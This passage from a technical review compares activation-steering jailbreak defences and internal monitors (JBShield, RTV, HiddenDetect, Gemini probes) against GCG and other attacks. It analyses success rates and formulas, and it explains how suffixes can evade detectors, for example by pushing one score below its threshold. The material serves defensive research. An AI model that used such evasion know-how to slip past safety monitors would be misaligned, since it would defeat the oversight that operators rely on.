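The evidence that the defence needs a flexible network is weaker. Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the defence against GCG on Mistral. The undefended model had a StrongREJECT score of 63.3 out of 100. A single linear step reduced this to 8.1, repeated linear steps to 7.5, and the full network to 7.1, so a single linear step achieved most of the reduction.

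### Results against GCG suffixes

Zhao et al. and Sheng et al. both tested GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B and used GPT-4o to judge the answers, but their results are not comparable. GCG succeeded against undefended Qwen 12% of the time in Zhao et al.'s test and 78% of the time in Sheng et al.'s, so the two sets of attack prompts must have differed greatly in strength.

The next table gives GCG's success rate in the AdaSteer test, converted from defence success rates. Jailbreak Antidote is the fixed-strength method of Shen and colleagues.

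| Model | Undefended | CAST | Jailbreak Antidote | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 34% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 6% | 2% | 14% |

Against GCG, AdaSteer helped substantially only on Llama, and the fixed-strength method did better on all three models. Every rate in the table is even, which suggests that the test used about 50 prompts. If so, the rise from 10% to 14% on Gemma amounts to two prompts and may be noise. AdaSteer worked against a wider range of attacks. Averaged over seven attacks, it reduced the success rate on Qwen from 59% to 8%, compared with 30% for Jailbreak Antidote. Jailbreak Antidote stopped almost none of the attacks that hide a request inside a task such as editing a table. This test gives an operator worried only about GCG suffixes little reason to prefer AdaSteer's adaptive strength, except that it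 usually caused less over-refusal.

Sheng and colleagues used 100 requests from AdvBench. They excluded the attacks they tested, including GCG, from the training set, so the map had not been fitted to GCG suffixes.

| Model | Undefended | CAST | Constant refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

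The constant vector stopped every GCG prompt but severely degraded the model's handling of harmless ones. AlphaSteer stopped almost as many GCG prompts, which is good evidence that the null-space constraint removes little of the protection against ordinary GCG suffixes.

CAST's results differ between the two tests. In the AdaSteer test it stopped few GCG prompts, and on Qwen more attacks succeeded with it than without it. In the AlphaSteer test it stopped nearly all of them on Llama and Qwen, but all three models scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks with CAST. Sheng and colleagues think the condition wrongly classified mathematics problems as malicious. AlpacaEval scores with CAST were also lower in their test, at 27% on Qwen and 25% on Gemma, compared with 48% and 50% in the AdaSteer test. CAST probably steered a much larger share of prompts in the AlphaSteer test. A low attack success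 rate for a conditional method therefore means little unless we also know how often the condition fires on harmless prompts.

Chen and colleagues measured GCG differently, with average StrongREJECT scores on HarmBench requests. The table multiplies the scores by 100.

| Model | Undefended | AlphaSteer | Steering field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.8 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
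| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The abstract calls such figures attack success rates, but a score of 4.3 could come from a few very harmful answers or many slightly harmful ones. The steering field clearly reduced the harm on all three models, but its lead over AlphaSteer is only 0.4 to 2.3 points, and the paper gives no margin of error. The comparison may understate the field's advantage, because the field had trained on none of the six attacks in the test, while the AlphaSteer scores for Mistral match those of a version trained on all six, including GCG. Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model to disrupt its own activations when it produces harmful content, scored 3.1 on Llama 3, so fine-tuning can work at least as well as the field. The suffixes in this test were not designed to evade the field, and the field's score on Mistral roughly doubled when they were.

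## JBShield: detecting two concepts and correcting both

CAST and FGAS steer whenever a prompt looks harmful, whether or not it contains an attack. JBShield, which Zhang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2025, tests separately for harm and for signs of an attack. Its detector, JBShield-D, and its correction, JBShield-M, use the same two directions.

The first direction, which the researchers call the toxic concept, separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, the jailbreak concept, separates harmful requests with an attack added from plain harmful ones. The researchers think it represents the signal that overrides the harm signal during an attack. The defender needs examples of the attack to find this second direction.

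### Calibrating the two directions

The defender collects $N$ harmless prompts, $N$ plain harmful prompts and $N$ attacked prompts. Zhang and colleagues settled on $N = 30$, so each attack needs 90 prompts. With $h_l(p)$ as the last-token activation of prompt $p$ at layer $l$, the toxic direction takes three steps:

1. Pair each harmful prompt with a randomly chosen harmless one.
2. Subtract the harmless prompt's activation from the harmful prompt's to get a difference $d_i$.
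3. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix and take its top right singular vector, $v_t$.

The singular vector is the vector of length 1 that best lines up with all the differences together:

$$d_i = h_l(p_i^{\text{harmful}}) - h_l(p_i^{\text{harmless}}), \qquad v_t = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (d_i \cdot v)^2.$$

If the differences mostly point the same way, $v_t$ is close to the difference in means. If they vary a lot, $v_t$ may reflect another contrast, such as topic or length. Ideally, the two prompts in a pair would differ only in whether they are harmful. Real collections rarely contain such pairs, but Zhang and colleagues argue from their detection results that random pairing is good enough.

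The jailbreak direction $v_j$ comes from the same calculation, with attacked prompts in place of the harmful ones and plain harmful prompts in place of the harmless ones.

Each direction has its own layer. For the toxic direction, the defender picks the layer at which paired harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest average cosine similarity:

$$l_t = \arg\min_l \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\left(h_l(p_i^{\text{harmful}}),\, h_l(p_i^{\text{harmless}})\right).$$

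The same comparison, applied to attacked and plain harmful prompts, gives the jailbreak layer $l_j$. This rule is quick, but it doesn't account for how much prompts of the same kind differ. A layer with widely scattered activations would have a low average similarity even if it didn't separate the two kinds of prompt well.

### Detecting a jailbreak

To test a new prompt $p$, the detector subtracts the average harmless activation at layer $l_t$ and measures how well the remainder lines up with the toxic direction. It does the same at layer $l_j$ with the average harmful activation and the jailbreak direction:

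$$s_t = \cos\left(h_{l_t}(p) - \bar h_{l_t}^{\text{harmless}},\; v_t\right), \qquad s_j = \cos\left(h_{l_j}(p) - \bar h_{l_j}^{\text{harmful}},\; v_j\right).$$

Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison as another singular value decomposition, but applied to a single difference vector, this only rescales the vector to length 1. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) writes it in the simpler form. The defender also has to check the sign of each singular vector, as with Jailbreak Antidote's direction.

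Each score has a threshold, set by Youden's J statistic. For a threshold $T$, this is the share of positive examples above $T$ minus the share of negative examples above it:

$$J(T) = \mathrm{TPR}(T) - \mathrm{FPR}(T).$$

The defender sets each threshold to the value with the largest $J$. For the toxic threshold $T_t$, the positive examples are the plain harmful prompts in the calibration set and the negative examples are the harmless prompts. For the jailbreak threshold $T_j$, the attacked prompts are positive and the plain harmful prompts are negative. The defender therefore sets $T_t$ without using any attacked prompts, although the detector later has to recognise harm in them.

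The detector flags a prompt only if $s_t \ge T_t$ and $s_j \ge T_j$. A plain harmful request should reach the toxic threshold $T_t$ but not the jailbreak threshold $T_j$, which leaves the model to refuse it as usual. A harmless request inside a jailbreak template should reach only $T_j$. Requiring both scores should reduce false alarms, but an attack can evade detection by pushing just one score below its threshold.

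The toxic score depends on the direction, but not the size, of a prompt's difference from the harmless average. In the toy example, the attacked request at (0.3, 1.1, 1.6) differs from the average answered prompt by (0.3, 0.1, 1.6). The cosine similarity between this difference and the toxic direction (1, 0, 0) is only 0.18. If the third coordinate were 0 instead of 1.6, the cosine similarity would be 0.95, though the projection along the toxic direction would still be 0.3. A suffix can therefore lower the toxic score by adding large changes in unrelated directions, as well as by weakening the harm signal.

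### Correcting the activations

The correction adds the toxic direction at one layer and subtracts the jailbreak direction at the other:

$$h'_{l_t} = h_{l_t} + \delta_t v_t, \qquad h'_{l_j} = h_{l_j} - \delta_j v_j.$$

The strengths come from the calibration set. Each is the gap between the average projections of the two kinds of prompt:

$$\delta_t = \overline{h_{l_t}^{\text{harmful}}\cdot v_t} - \overline{h_{l_t}^{\text{harmless}}\cdot v_t}, \qquad \delta_j = \overline{h_{l_j}^{\text{attacked}}\cdot v_j} - \overline{h_{l_j}^{\text{harmful}}\cdot v_j}.$$

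Unlike with Jailbreak Antidote's fixed vectors, the defender does not have to find a strength by trial and error. Subtracting $\delta_j v_j$ moves the average attacked prompt back to the level of the average plain harmful prompt along the jailbreak direction. Adding $\delta_t v_t$ raises a prompt along the toxic direction by the gap between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one.

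The two corrections may overlap. In the toy example, suppose that the attacked request is typical of its kind and both corrections act at the same layer. The jailbreak direction then runs from (2, 1, 0) to (0.3, 1.1, 1.6), so it points partly away from refusal. Subtracting it returns the request to (2, 1, 0). Adding only the toxic direction, with $\delta_t = 2$, would also be enough, since it raises the first coordinate from 0.3 to 2.3. Applying both corrections raises that coordinate to 4, twice the average for refused prompts. In a real model the corrections usually act at different layers, so their effects may not simply add.

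Both correction strengths stay the same for every corrected prompt and throughout the answer. Zhang and colleagues see this as a weakness because the two concepts can become stronger or weaker as the model writes, so they suggest a strength that adapts.

### How well the detector works

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used 850 harmless prompts from Alpaca, 850 harmful prompts from two collections, and 32,600 prompts altered by nine attacks. Two of the attacks, GCG and SAA, search for suffixes. SAA combines its random search with a handwritten template. The other seven were AutoDAN, PAIR, a collection of jailbreak prompts people had shared online, translation into Zulu, encoding in Base64, DrAttack and Puzzler. DrAttack splits a request into parts and reassembles it, and Puzzler replaces the request with indirect clues.

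They summarise detection with the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}},$$

where TP counts the attacks caught, FN the attacks missed and FP the harmless prompts flagged. Averaged over all models and attacks, JBShield's F1 score was 0.94. Against GCG it was 0.96 or higher on four models and 0.86 on Llama 2.

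The best rival was the original Llama Guard, with an average F1 score of 0.75. The paper also compares accuracy, 0.95 for JBShield against 0.62 for Llama Guard, but it seems to measure accuracy differently for the two. The researchers report using equal numbers of attacked and harmless prompts, so even a filter that flagged nothing would be right half the time, yet some rival filters have an accuracy of zero. For the rivals, "accuracy" is probably the share of attacks caught, while JBShield's figures fit the usual meaning. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and JBShield still has a clear lead on them.

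The concept directions seem to matter for detection. As a check, Zhang and colleagues built a simpler detector that compared a prompt's activation directly with the average harmless and harmful activations. Its average F1 score was 0.62. Against GCG, it scored 0.46 on Mistral and at most 0.04 on the other models.

The first of two further tests on harmless prompts used OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of prompts that sound toxic but are not. JBShield wrongly flagged 6% of them on Mistral, 4% on Vicuna 7B and none on the other three models. This is a good result on the kind of prompt that a fixed push towards refusal handles worst. It is also what the double test should achieve, since these prompts contain no attack.

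The detector did less well in the second test, which replaced the harmful request in each of 850 AutoDAN prompts with a harmless one. The jailbreak template remained, so only the detector's toxic test could clear these prompts. It cleared 91 to 97% of them on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna 7B, but only 19% on Mistral and Vicuna 13B. In those last two models, the toxic direction evidently responds to both the template and the request. Zhang and colleagues call this a slight decline, which seems too mild given that the detector flagged four out of five harmless prompts. Few ordinary users write such prompts, so the practical effect may be small, but the result weakens the claim that the detector measures two separate concepts. The experiment used AutoDAN templates, so it doesn't directly show how the detector would treat a harmless request with a GCG suffix.

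### How many examples the defender needs

The researchers tried five values of $N$ on Mistral to choose the size of the calibration set. The table gives the F1 scores for five of the nine attacks.

| Attack | $N=10$ | $N=20$ | $N=30$ | $N=40$ | $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| PAIR | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Prompts shared online | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
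| DrAttack | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Base64 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Ten examples were plenty for Base64, whose prompts all share an obvious format, and gave fairly good results for GCG. They were far too few for PAIR, where the reported F1 score of 0.18 and accuracy of 0.55 imply that the detector caught only about one prompt in ten. PAIR rewrites each request differently, so a small sample may not show what its prompts have in common.

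For DrAttack and the prompts shared online, the score fell as the number of examples grew. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, an odd explanation because more examples usually reduce overfitting. A different random sample can change the chosen layers, both directions and both thresholds, and Zhang and colleagues note in the appendix to their published code that results vary with the choice of calibration set. The table has no margins of error, so differences of a few points may be noise, though the jump for PAIR between 10 and 20 examples is probably too large for that.

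### Attack success with the correction

For GCG, SAA, AutoDAN, PAIR and DrAttack, the researchers generated 50 new prompts against the defended model. For the other four attacks, which do not use information from the target model, they drew 50 existing prompts. Attacking the defended model directly is a harder test than replaying old GCG suffixes, although the search was not designed to avoid the detector.

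SORRY-Bench, a language model trained to recognise unsafe compliance, judged most of the answers, and people judged the Zulu and Base64 ones. The model's labels closely matched human labels on GCG, with F1 scores of 0.97 to 1.00 on 50 prompts per attack.

| Model | GCG, undefended | GCG, JBShield | Nine attacks, undefended | Nine attacks, JBShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 36% | 77% | 10% |
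| Vicuna 7B | 86% | 18% | 69% | 3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 78% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

With JBShield, the average ASR across all models and attacks fell from 61% to a reported 2%, though the individual results average 2.6%. GCG was the most successful attack against the defence, with an average ASR of 11% across the five models. SAA's ASR, the other suffix attack's, fell from 98% to 12% on Mistral and to zero on the other four models. JBShield therefore stopped most suffixes, but the 2% average overstates its protection against GCG.

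SafeDecoding, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to steer word choice towards safe answers, did better than JBShield against GCG on Vicuna 7B. It stopped every GCG prompt, while JBShield let 18% through. But GCG still succeeded against SafeDecoding 70% of the time on Mistral and 34% on Llama 3, so JBShield was more consistent.

On Mistral, the detector's accuracy had been 0.97 on equal numbers of attacked and harmless prompts, so it missed at most 6% of ordinary GCG prompts. Yet 36% of the new prompts succeeded. The success rates alone are not enough to tell whether this happened because the search against the defended model found suffixes that the detector misses more often, or because the correction failed on many prompts that the detector had flagged.

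Zhang and colleagues also removed each correction in turn. Average ASR rose to 12% without the toxic correction and to 13% without the jailbreak correction. Either correction alone therefore produced most of the drop from 61%, as one would expect if the two overlap. Much of the increase came from Mistral, where Puzzler's success rate rose from 0% to 100% when either correction was removed.

GCG did not follow this pattern. Its success rate on Mistral was 20% with only one correction, compared with 36% with the full defence. On Vicuna 7B it was 4% or less, compared with 18%. Chance may explain part of the gap, because each test used 50 prompts and a new search. Still, the ablation provides no evidence that a defender concerned only with GCG needs both corrections, and one might work at least as well.

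JBShield appears to have little effect on ordinary use. MMLU scores changed by less than 2%, and answering took about as long as before. But MMLU questions contain no attacks, so they should rarely trigger the correction. The test is good evidence that the detector seldom fires on exam questions, but it provides little evidence about answer quality when the detector wrongly fires.

The USENIX conference page for Zhang and colleagues' paper lists a badge for reproduced results. The reproduction makes a simple error in running the experiments less likely, but it did not test the defense on new attacks.

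### Knowing the attack in advance

In the main experiments, the defender has 30 examples of the attack that the detector is then tested on. The jailbreak direction, its layer and its threshold all depend on those examples. Derya and Sunar point out that this assumes the defender knows which family of attack each incoming prompt belongs to, which a real operator does not know.

An operator could avoid this problem by running a detector for every known attack and flagging a prompt if any of them fires, but false alarms would accumulate. If nine detectors each flagged 3% of harmless prompts independently, together they would flag 24% of them. The real figure should be lower, because detectors calibrated on the same harmful and harmless prompts would share the toxic test, which a prompt must trigger to be flagged. But in a model such as Mistral, where the toxic test also reacts to templates,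 the test might rule out fewer harmless prompts than the operator hopes.

The other option is to rely on one detector to recognise attacks it has not seen. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Mistral by calibrating on one attack and testing on another. The F1 score stayed above 0.86 in most cases, and AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64 prompts were easy to detect whichever attack was used for calibration. For Puzzler, the score fell below 0.2, mainly because of false alarms. They think Puzzler activates the toxic concept at a very different strength from the other attacks. These results suggest that different attacks have much in common in Mistral's activations. But Mistral was also one of the two models whose toxic test reacted to AutoDAN templates around harmless requests, so part of the transfer may come from a general response to unusual prompts, which would also produce false alarms on unusual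 but harmless ones.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for JBShield in *Hiding in Plain Text*. They used GPT-4.1 to write prompts that keep a harmful goal but present it in many different ways, such as a scene in a film script. JBShield's accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.75 across eight models, including 0.60 on Vicuna 7B, where guessing on a balanced set would give 0.5. Farzam and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, and the result may depend partly on how they calibrated JBShield. The result suggests that 30 examples may not be enough when an attack takes many forms, but it is not evidence of a weakness against GCG suffixes, because the prompts are readable.

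### When the correction acts

Published accounts differ on how JBShield's correction depends on its detector. Zhang and colleagues write that the correction starts once the detector has found both the toxic and jailbreak concepts in a prompt, and then changes both together. Derya and Sunar write that each concept is corrected separately, so detecting the toxic concept is enough to add the toxic direction, and detecting the jailbreak concept is enough to subtract the jailbreak direction.

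The original paper partly supports both readings. Its overview ties the correction to a detected jailbreak, but it also claims that weakening the jailbreak concept limits the damage from prompts that get past detection, which would be impossible if the correction acted only on flagged prompts. In an additional experiment, the researchers ran plain harmful requests with only the toxic test and the toxic correction, so the correction did not depend on a jailbreak signal. On Mistral, this lowered the share of unsafe answers to AdvBench requests from 30% to zero.

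The difference matters most for attacks that lower one score. With a joint switch, a suffix that brings the toxic score just below its threshold turns off the whole defence. With separate switches, JBShield would still subtract the jailbreak direction, and the ablation suggests that this alone can stop many attacks. But it would also steer more prompts that contain no attack, because a harmless request could trigger a correction by exceeding just one threshold. Operators should therefore check which rule the code follows before relying on either the false positive rates for the joint test or the success rates for the correction.

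## Monitors that read several layers or tokens

JBShield computes each of its two scores from the last token at a single layer, so it can miss traces that a suffix leaves at other layers or tokens. Other monitors combine readings from more layers, more tokens, or both. The extra readings make an attack harder to hide, but they also give a harmless prompt more chances to look unusual, so it matters how a monitor combines them.

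### Refusal words at several layers

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines layers but still reads only the last token. It monitors vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and builds its refusal vector from words instead of average activations. The researchers first collected words that the models often used when refusing. They then multiplied last-token activations by the matrix that turns activations into word scores, and added any refusal-related words from the five highest-scoring at each layer. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "dangerous", so it covers warnings about harm as well as refusals.

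The refusal vector has a 1 for each word on the list and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. If $z_l$ holds the word scores at layer $l$ and $R$ is the list, the cosine similarity between the two is

$$F_l = \frac{\sum_{w \in R} z_{l,w}}{\sqrt{|R|}\;\lVert z_l \rVert}.$$

The similarity $F_l$ at layer $l$ is high when the refusal words score well compared with the rest of the vocabulary. To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six unsafe and six safe examples and calculated the gap between the two groups' average similarities at each layer. They kept every layer from the first to the last where this gap was larger than at the model's final layer. In one 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, these were layers 16 to 29. The monitor calculates the area under the curve of $F_l$ over these layers and flags the prompt if the area is above a threshold.

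Jiang and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. HiddenDetect averaged 0.92 on LLaVA, 0.90 on CogVLM and 0.83 on Qwen-VL across four test collections. GradSafe, a detector based on gradients, averaged 0.80, 0.78 and 0.72 on the same three models. The hardest text prompts were in XSTest, where HiddenDetect scored between 0.76 and 0.87.

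The monitor's score depended heavily on which layers it read. On harmful instructions that an attacker had written into an image, it scored 0.83 with the selected layers, 0.64 with all layers, and 0.50 with all but the selected layers. Reading more layers can make a monitor worse because layers that carry no signal add noise to the total.

None of the tests of HiddenDetect used optimised suffixes, and it may miss them. It flags prompts with a strong refusal signal at the last token, but GCG suffixes weaken that signal. Jiang and colleagues found that other jailbreaks also produced a weaker refusal signal than direct requests, and that the signal peaked in later layers. Adding up the signal across several layers helps if it survives in some of them, but a suffix that weakens it in all of them will make the prompt look harmless.

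### Distance from two clusters

Derya and Sunar also measure refusal at several layers, but their monitor does not expect attacks to score high. Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) learns what ordinary harmless prompts and plain harmful prompts look like, and flags any prompt that resembles neither. They built it for Llama 3 8B in five steps:

1. Take 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and calculate the difference in means at layers 18, 25 and 32. This gives a refusal direction for each layer.
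2. For every prompt, calculate the cosine similarity between the activation and the layer's refusal direction at each of the last five tokens. Three layers and five tokens give 15 numbers, which the researchers call a fingerprint.
3. Calculate the average fingerprint of the harmless prompts and of the harmful prompts, and how the 15 numbers vary together within each group.
4. Score a new prompt by its distance from the nearer of the two groups.
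5. Flag the prompt if its score is above the 95th percentile of the calibration prompts' scores, so that about 5% of legitimate prompts would be flagged.

The researchers picked layer 18 because removing the refusal direction around that depth made the model most unsafe. Layer 32 is the model's last layer, and layer 25 lies between the two.

The distance in the fourth step is the Mahalanobis distance, a standard tool for finding outliers. Ordinary distance treats every number alike. Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as large if it is unusual for the group, given how much each number varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. For a fingerprint $f$ and a group with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

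$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}.$$

RTV's score is $M = \min(d_+, d_-)$, where $d_+$ is the distance from the harmless group and $d_-$ is the distance from the harmful group.

An invented example with two readings instead of 15 shows why this can reveal an attack. Suppose harmless prompts have an average similarity to refusal of −0.2 at each of two layers, and harmful prompts average 0.4. Within each group, each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.8, so a prompt with a high reading at one layer usually has a high reading at the other. If the groups follow a normal distribution, about 95% of each group lies within a distance of 2.45 of its average, so 2.45 can serve as the threshold.

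| Invented prompt | Layer A | Layer B | Distance from harmless | Distance from harmful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Plain harmful | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmful with a suffix | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The attacked prompt is only two standard deviations from the harmless average at layer A and two from the harmful average at layer B. Neither reading would be very unusual by itself, but the two disagree, unlike the readings from legitimate prompts. A harmless prompt at (0.0, 0.0) would score only 2.1, because both of its readings have moved together.

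A plain harmful prompt should pass this test, because RTV, like JBShield, relies on the model's own refusal training to handle harmful requests that carry no attack. The 5% target covers harmless and plain harmful prompts together, and a false alarm on a harmful prompt matters little to the operator.

The small number of readings makes the method practical. A covariance matrix for 15 numbers has 120 distinct entries, while one for a full Llama 3 activation of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million. Even 120 entries are hard to estimate from 100 prompts, so Derya and Sunar use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which blends the measured covariance with a simpler matrix to make the result more stable.

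The paper contains a sign error. Its formula subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one, so the resulting direction points towards refusal and harmful prompts should have positive similarities. But its plots show mostly positive similarities for harmless prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts, so the plotted direction must point away from refusal. The error doesn't affect detection, because flipping the sign of all 15 numbers leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged. But anyone who took the sign from the plots and used the vector for steering would push the model the wrong way.

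### What RTV catches and misses

Derya and Sunar got the idea for RTV from suffixes they had optimised to evade JBShield. At layer 18, prompts with these suffixes lay between the harmless and harmful groups, but by layer 32 they had moved towards the harmful one. Their median score was 7.1, compared with 2.7 for each of the legitimate groups. RTV caught all 164 adversarial prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, and 81.1% of them at a rate of 1%, though the 1% rate depends on only two of the 200 legitimate test prompts.

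These suffixes were designed to evade JBShield, not RTV, and they inspired RTV's design, so they are a favourable test for RTV. They still allow a comparison between versions of the monitor. With five tokens, RTV caught 97.6% using layer 18 alone and 99.4% using layers 18 and 32. With only the last token, it caught 92.7% using all three layers. In this test, one well-chosen layer was enough for most of the detection, and reading several tokens helped more than reading several layers.

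Results for nine standard attacks are more informative. None of these attacks targeted RTV. The researchers tested each one with 50 prompts on Llama 3 8B and kept the same calibration throughout.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| SAA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| PAIR | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Prompts shared online | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| DrAttack | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Puzzler | 0.99 | 1.00 |
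| Zulu | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Base64 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

RTV missed 12% of the GCG prompts, although it was designed to exploit GCG's effect on the refusal direction. With 50 prompts, the true detection rate for GCG could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. RTV also missed 28% of AutoDAN prompts and 42% of PAIR prompts. Derya and Sunar explain that PAIR's fluent prompts produce fingerprints close to those of harmless prompts, and an outlier test cannot catch an attack whose fingerprint falls inside the harmless cluster.

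The two columns may not measure the same thing. A detection rate on 50 prompts must be a multiple of 0.02, so it can't be 0.97 or 0.77. JBShield's figures are probably accuracy on equal numbers of attacked and harmless prompts, the measure that Zhang and colleagues reported. If so, an accuracy of 0.77 on PAIR with 5% false alarms would mean that JBShield caught about 59% of the attacks, almost the same as RTV. JBShield would still lead on GCG, because an accuracy of 0.98 means it caught at least 96% of those attacks.

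JBShield also had the advantage of examples of each attack, while RTV used no attack examples and a single detector for all attacks. RTV is therefore the more realistic design for attacks the defender has never seen, though it detects ordinary GCG suffixes somewhat less well.

RTV's perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 can't count as attack detection without a control. RTV flags prompts with unusual fingerprints, and the harmless prompts used to calibrate it came from Alpaca, nearly all in plain English. A harmless question in Zulu might look just as unusual as an attack in Zulu. Derya and Sunar report false alarms only for Alpaca prompts and plain harmful requests, so a service with users in many languages would have to measure the false alarm rate in those languages itself.

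Even for Alpaca prompts, the false positive rate is uncertain. In a supplementary test with 100 calibration prompts per group, RTV flagged 7% of harmless prompts and 3% of plain harmful ones. These rates average exactly 5% because the researchers set the detection threshold using the test prompts. A threshold set in advance on the calibration prompts could produce more false positives, because those prompts also determine the two clusters and tend to lie closer to them than new prompts do.

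RTV's choice of tokens also leaves out some useful information. In Llama 3's usual chat template, five tokens follow the user's message. If the researchers used that template, all five readings come after the suffix, so the suffix can affect every one. A monitor that also read the request before the suffix would include activations that the suffix cannot change.

### Scoring every token of the prompt

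Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from every token of the prompt, but not the answer, at one layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Most of the probes first use a small network to convert each token's activation into a shorter vector $y_j$. They then multiply this by a learned vector $v$ to score the token, and combine all the token scores into one. Averaging is the simplest way to combine them, but it works badly for long prompts. In their long-context tests, the researchers placed a harmful request within computer code, and comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, a 20-token request would contribute about 0.002% of the scores being averaged.

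Their MultiMax probe takes the highest score instead. It has several heads, each with its own vector $v_h$, and adds up the highest score from each:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h} \max_j \left(v_h \cdot y_j\right).$$

A maximum finds a short request in a long prompt, but one stray token can also set it off. Depending on how they were trained, probes that combined scores in this way flagged between 2% and 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a compromise for their further tests. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, calculates a weighted average in each window, and takes the highest result:

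$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j\, (v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}.$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ come from a learned attention rule, so some tokens count more than others. The formula shows one of the probe's ten heads.

This invented example compares the three methods, using a window of two tokens and equal weights. A harmful request has four tokens that score −1, 2, 4 and 3, followed by a suffix of twelve tokens that each score −1. A harmless prompt has one stray token that scores 4 and fifteen tokens that each score −1.

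| Invented prompt | Average | Highest token | Highest two-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2.0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| The same request with a suffix | −0.25 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Harmless prompt with a stray token | −0.69 | 4 | 1.5 |

The suffix lowers the average but doesn't change the other two scores. No suffix can lower those two, because a suffix can't change the activations on the request's own tokens and extra tokens can't lower a maximum. So if a window inside the request already scores above the threshold, the attacker can't get the prompt past the probe by optimising the suffix.

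This protection follows from the formula, but Kramár and colleagues do not test it separately. An attacker who rewords the request, or puts text before it, changes those activations. A probe might also flag a plain request only because the template tokens after it score high, and a suffix can still lower that score. Even so, the rule has a clear advantage over monitors that read only the end of the prompt, and the defender doesn't need to know where the suffix starts.

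The next table compares the chosen probe with two simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to classify the prompt from its text. The first two columns of figures show false alarms, and the other three show missed attacks.

| Classifier | Harmless coding prompts | Harmless security questions | Plain attacks | Long attacks | Existing jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
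| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

For the last column, the researchers applied public jailbreak methods, including appending a suffix as in the original GCG paper, to harmful cyber prompts, which gave about 17,000 test prompts. The rolling-window probe missed 2.4% of them, compared with 70.5% for the linear probe that averages over tokens. The paper gives no separate figure for suffixes, and these were existing methods, not suffixes optimised against Gemini or the probe.

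The attention probe, which takes one weighted average over the whole prompt, did just as well on existing jailbreaks. The results therefore support giving more weight to the important tokens, but taking the maximum showed a benefit only in long prompts. The linear probe may also be an unfairly weak baseline, because the researchers suspect their training setup favored larger probes. An automated search gives some independent support for the maximum. AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, started from an attention probe and arrived at designs much like MultiMax.

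A probe costs very little to run, because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers with similar error rates. They also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade, in which a cheap classifier handles the clear cases and passes the rest to an expensive one:

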